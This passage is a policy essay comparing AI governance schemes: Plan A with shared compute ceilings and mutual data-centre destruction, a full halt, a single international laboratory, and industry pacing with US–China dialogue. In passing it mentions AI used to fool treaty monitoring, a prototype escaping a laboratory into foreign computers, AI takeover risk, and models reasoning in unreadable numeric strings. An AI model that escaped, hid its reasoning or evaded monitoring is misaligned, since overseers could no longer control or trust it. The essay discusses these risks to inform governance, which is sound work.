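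The hidden chips set another deadline, because a secret project using them might eventually reach superintelligence. The paper calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of existing chips would need more than a decade to do so, and that it has only about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts across the board, undetected, before 2040.

Better technology would also make secret projects easier to hide. Such a project can't now simply link ordinary computers together. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another of Alexander's essays, reports that the largest successful training run spread over many sites reached only 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. If a few university computers were ever enough, inspectors would have no realistic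 way to find every project.

Like Carlsmith, Alexander counts the other dangers the world faces while it waits as a reason to hurry. He thinks the world could wait decades despite them, but not centuries, so this is the weakest of the reasons.

The most important reason is the risk of collapse, but it doesn't settle whether Plan A is better than a halt. Suppose the agreement fails after three years. A halt would have given people three years of research with the help of existing AI. Plan A would also have given them better AIs to help with the research, and let them study systems closer to the dangerous ones. But their rivals would have the better AIs too, and everyone would start racing from a point closer to superintelligence. Plan A is better if those years produce a lot of alignment research that people can trust. People who think AI is bad at the most important parts of alignment research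 therefore have good reason to prefer a halt.

### What if the agreement breaks down?

Tom Davidson gives the best-known objection to the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building large buildings out of dry wood to study the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

Plan A holds back new AI methods from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres. It projects that the world's computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It also estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day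 in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

These last figures are probably too dramatic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that more computers don't shorten every step, such as a week's wait for the results of an experiment. If a tenth of the original year consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take at least five weeks, however many chips there were. That is still very little time for governments to notice what is happening and agree on what to do.

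How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If an early intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add little to the risk. Davidson contrasts this with a world where a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent. In that world, Plan A could supply the computing power for an explosion and greatly increase the risk.

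Kokotajlo replies that the growth in computing power should be reversible. Countries would put their new data centres where a rival could destroy them without killing many people. American ones might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending permission to continue. If either side broke the agreement, the other would destroy its new data centres, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. This is like the threats of sabotage that some strategists recommend today, except that the countries would agree on the targets in advance.

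Davidson doubts that a country would notice a violation and respond within days, especially if the cheater used AI to fool the monitoring. He is even less sure that it would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, the victim of cheating has to start the destruction and expect to lose its own data centres in return, whereas in a nuclear standoff each side avoids war by doing nothing. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

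China might have a particular reason to hesitate. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, where the threat doesn't reach them, and America's share of these exceeds China's by 80 to 8. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

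Davidson considers letting AI systems destroy the data centres without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but such a system would be a controlling AI with a very narrow job. A false alarm could wreck two economies, and a full rehearsal would wreck them too. The countries would also need the system in the 2030s, before the research meant to produce AIs fit for such a role was finished.

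He would rather stop chip production first and let AI methods improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres. His approach has serious drawbacks too. More efficient models might reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, whereas bigger models can write out their reasoning in words. Secret projects can also get hold of new methods more easily than chips.

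The comparison with dry wood leaves out an advantage of growing computing power. If a government hid 1.5 per cent of the world's chips in 2030 and everyone else's computing power then grew ten-thousandfold, the hidden chips would be a negligible share of the total. Under a strict halt, the same chips might be enough to overtake everyone. So Plan A protects the world better against a small secret project, while Davidson's alternative protects it better against a large country that openly leaves the agreement. Since Plan A considers the deal about as likely as not to dissolve or badly weaken by 2040, and gives a secret project only a 10 per cent chance, Davidson's worry seems more urgent.

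### Should everyone see the research?

Plan A would require companies to publish how they train their AIs, including their designs and alignment methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan, because regulators would use evidence that everyone could see to decide what to allow.

The Atomic Development Authority would have kept dangerous research to itself, whereas under Plan A many companies do the research and the whole world watches. Outsiders could notice a badly designed experiment, or find out that a company was training its AI to favour one politician. Rivals would also have less reason to fear the purpose of an unfamiliar project.

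The obvious objection is that people who want dangerous AI can read the research too. A secret project would get its methods from that research and would need only the chips. Davidson adds that companies may discover methods that regulators then forbid them to use. Over ten years many of these could accumulate, and a country that left the agreement could start using them all at once.

The authors reply that ideas are hard to contain in any case. In their scenario, companies also have less reason to look for powerful new methods, because they can't keep them secret and profit from them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions", and that the public could inspect the evidence for each ban and check the regulators' work. Krier, a critic who works on AI policy, had objected that a small elite would decide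 what people may study. The response says outsiders would have far more influence than they do now, when most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

The reply is convincing about methods that need huge numbers of chips, but much weaker if someone discovers a way to build powerful AI cheaply. Scientists have often published important discoveries, including the transformer, without making money from them, so removing the profits might not stop the discoveries. Publication is also the one part of Plan A that nobody could reverse. If an agreement breaks down, countries can destroy a data centre, but they can't make people forget a method. It would therefore be safer to publish each AI's values and safety tests immediately, and to let a smaller group of inspectors from several countries look at new training methods before they are published.

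### What would make China and the United States agree?

The Baruch Plan would have required the country that was behind to stop while the leader kept its advantage. Plan A is nearly the opposite, because China would see American methods and nearly catch up in computing power. Alexander therefore thinks China would welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing.

Americans might refuse for the same reason. Davidson fears that if the deal failed, Plan A would have left China much stronger than before, and that a Chinese victory might produce a single global dictator. He still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which would at least avoid the mistake of asking a rival to make the first concession.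 Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, so slowing American development would also slow China's.

### A single international laboratory

Governments could instead put all the dangerous research in one place. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. But CERN publishes its results, and any country may build its own particle accelerator. A laboratory for building dangerous prototypes would need both secrecy and a monopoly, so the Atomic Development Authority is a closer model. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something like this, called the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

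The table compares it with a halt, Plan A and the looser idea of pacing, in which companies agree to develop AI more slowly.

| Arrangement | What it permits | Who watches | What happens to the prototypes if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Study of existing models and small training runs | International inspectors | Few exist, apart from models built before the halt |
| Plan A | Companies may train AI up to a shared ceiling | Rival governments and, for research, the public | Rivals are supposed to destroy the new data centres, but stolen copies could survive |
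| Single laboratory | One joint project may build them | Member states and their scientists | The host or a departing member may keep copies |
| Pacing | Companies may build them, but more slowly | Outside evaluators | The companies keep them |

A single laboratory would make inspection simpler because any other large training run would break the rules, just as any private uranium mine would have done in 1946. The laboratory would also have no lawful competitor to overtake it, so its staff could spend an extra year investigating a worrying result.

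That works only if somebody in the laboratory is willing to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised project set thresholds in advance at which development must halt, and that both leaders and technical staff be able to call an emergency pause. The project should also keep checking whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and be ready to give up rapid development if it isn't. These rules are sensible, but a project that had spent ten years and a trillion dollars would find it hard to give up rapid development.

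Putting everything in one place also means that a single mistake, theft or coup could cause a catastrophe. A single laboratory might use one design for everything, so all its prototypes could have the same hidden fault. Plan A would instead have many companies in different countries, whose AIs would have different faults. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, gives a probability of about 70 per cent that this variety would last.

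The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants around the world to reduce the danger of seizure. This would work less well for AI, because a country that seized one data centre could copy the finished model and run it anywhere, whereas seizing an atomic plant would gain it only that plant. Using several sites would prevent any member from having a monopoly, but if the agreement broke down, every host could be left with its own prototype. A single site would give the host country an enormous advantage. A small neutral host might be less tempted to use the model, but it would be less able to defend it.

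Members of a joint laboratory could use what they learned there to build their own controlling AI at home, as with any shared controlling AI. The laboratory would therefore need nearly the same chip controls as a halt or Plan A, and couldn't replace them.

### Pacing and the US–China dialogue

Some AI companies have begun to support pacing, which requires much less from governments. Dario Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to scale up quickly, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries eventually cooperate too. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's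 commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down a little without an agreement and keep its lead for a while. If it is six months ahead and reduces its speed by a fifth, a rival that continues at the original speed needs two and a half years to catch up. But a small reduction might not give researchers enough time to study each prototype, and with a large one the company would soon lose its lead. Companies that agree on a common speed may violate competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products.

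Evaluation of AI labs has progressed further than international coordination. METR has already studied Anthropic from the inside, and Apollo Research is due to do the same at OpenAI. These evaluators can report that a prototype looks dangerous, but they have no power to stop it.

The American government hasn't given anyone that power either. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Under pacing, each company would therefore keep its prototypes and could speed up again whenever it thought its rivals had.

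Talks with China have started more modestly than Plan A would require. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. According to The Express Tribune, China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the dialogue nor the channel lets one country inspect the other's data centres. But if a prototype escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack, and a report through the channel could prevent a disaster.
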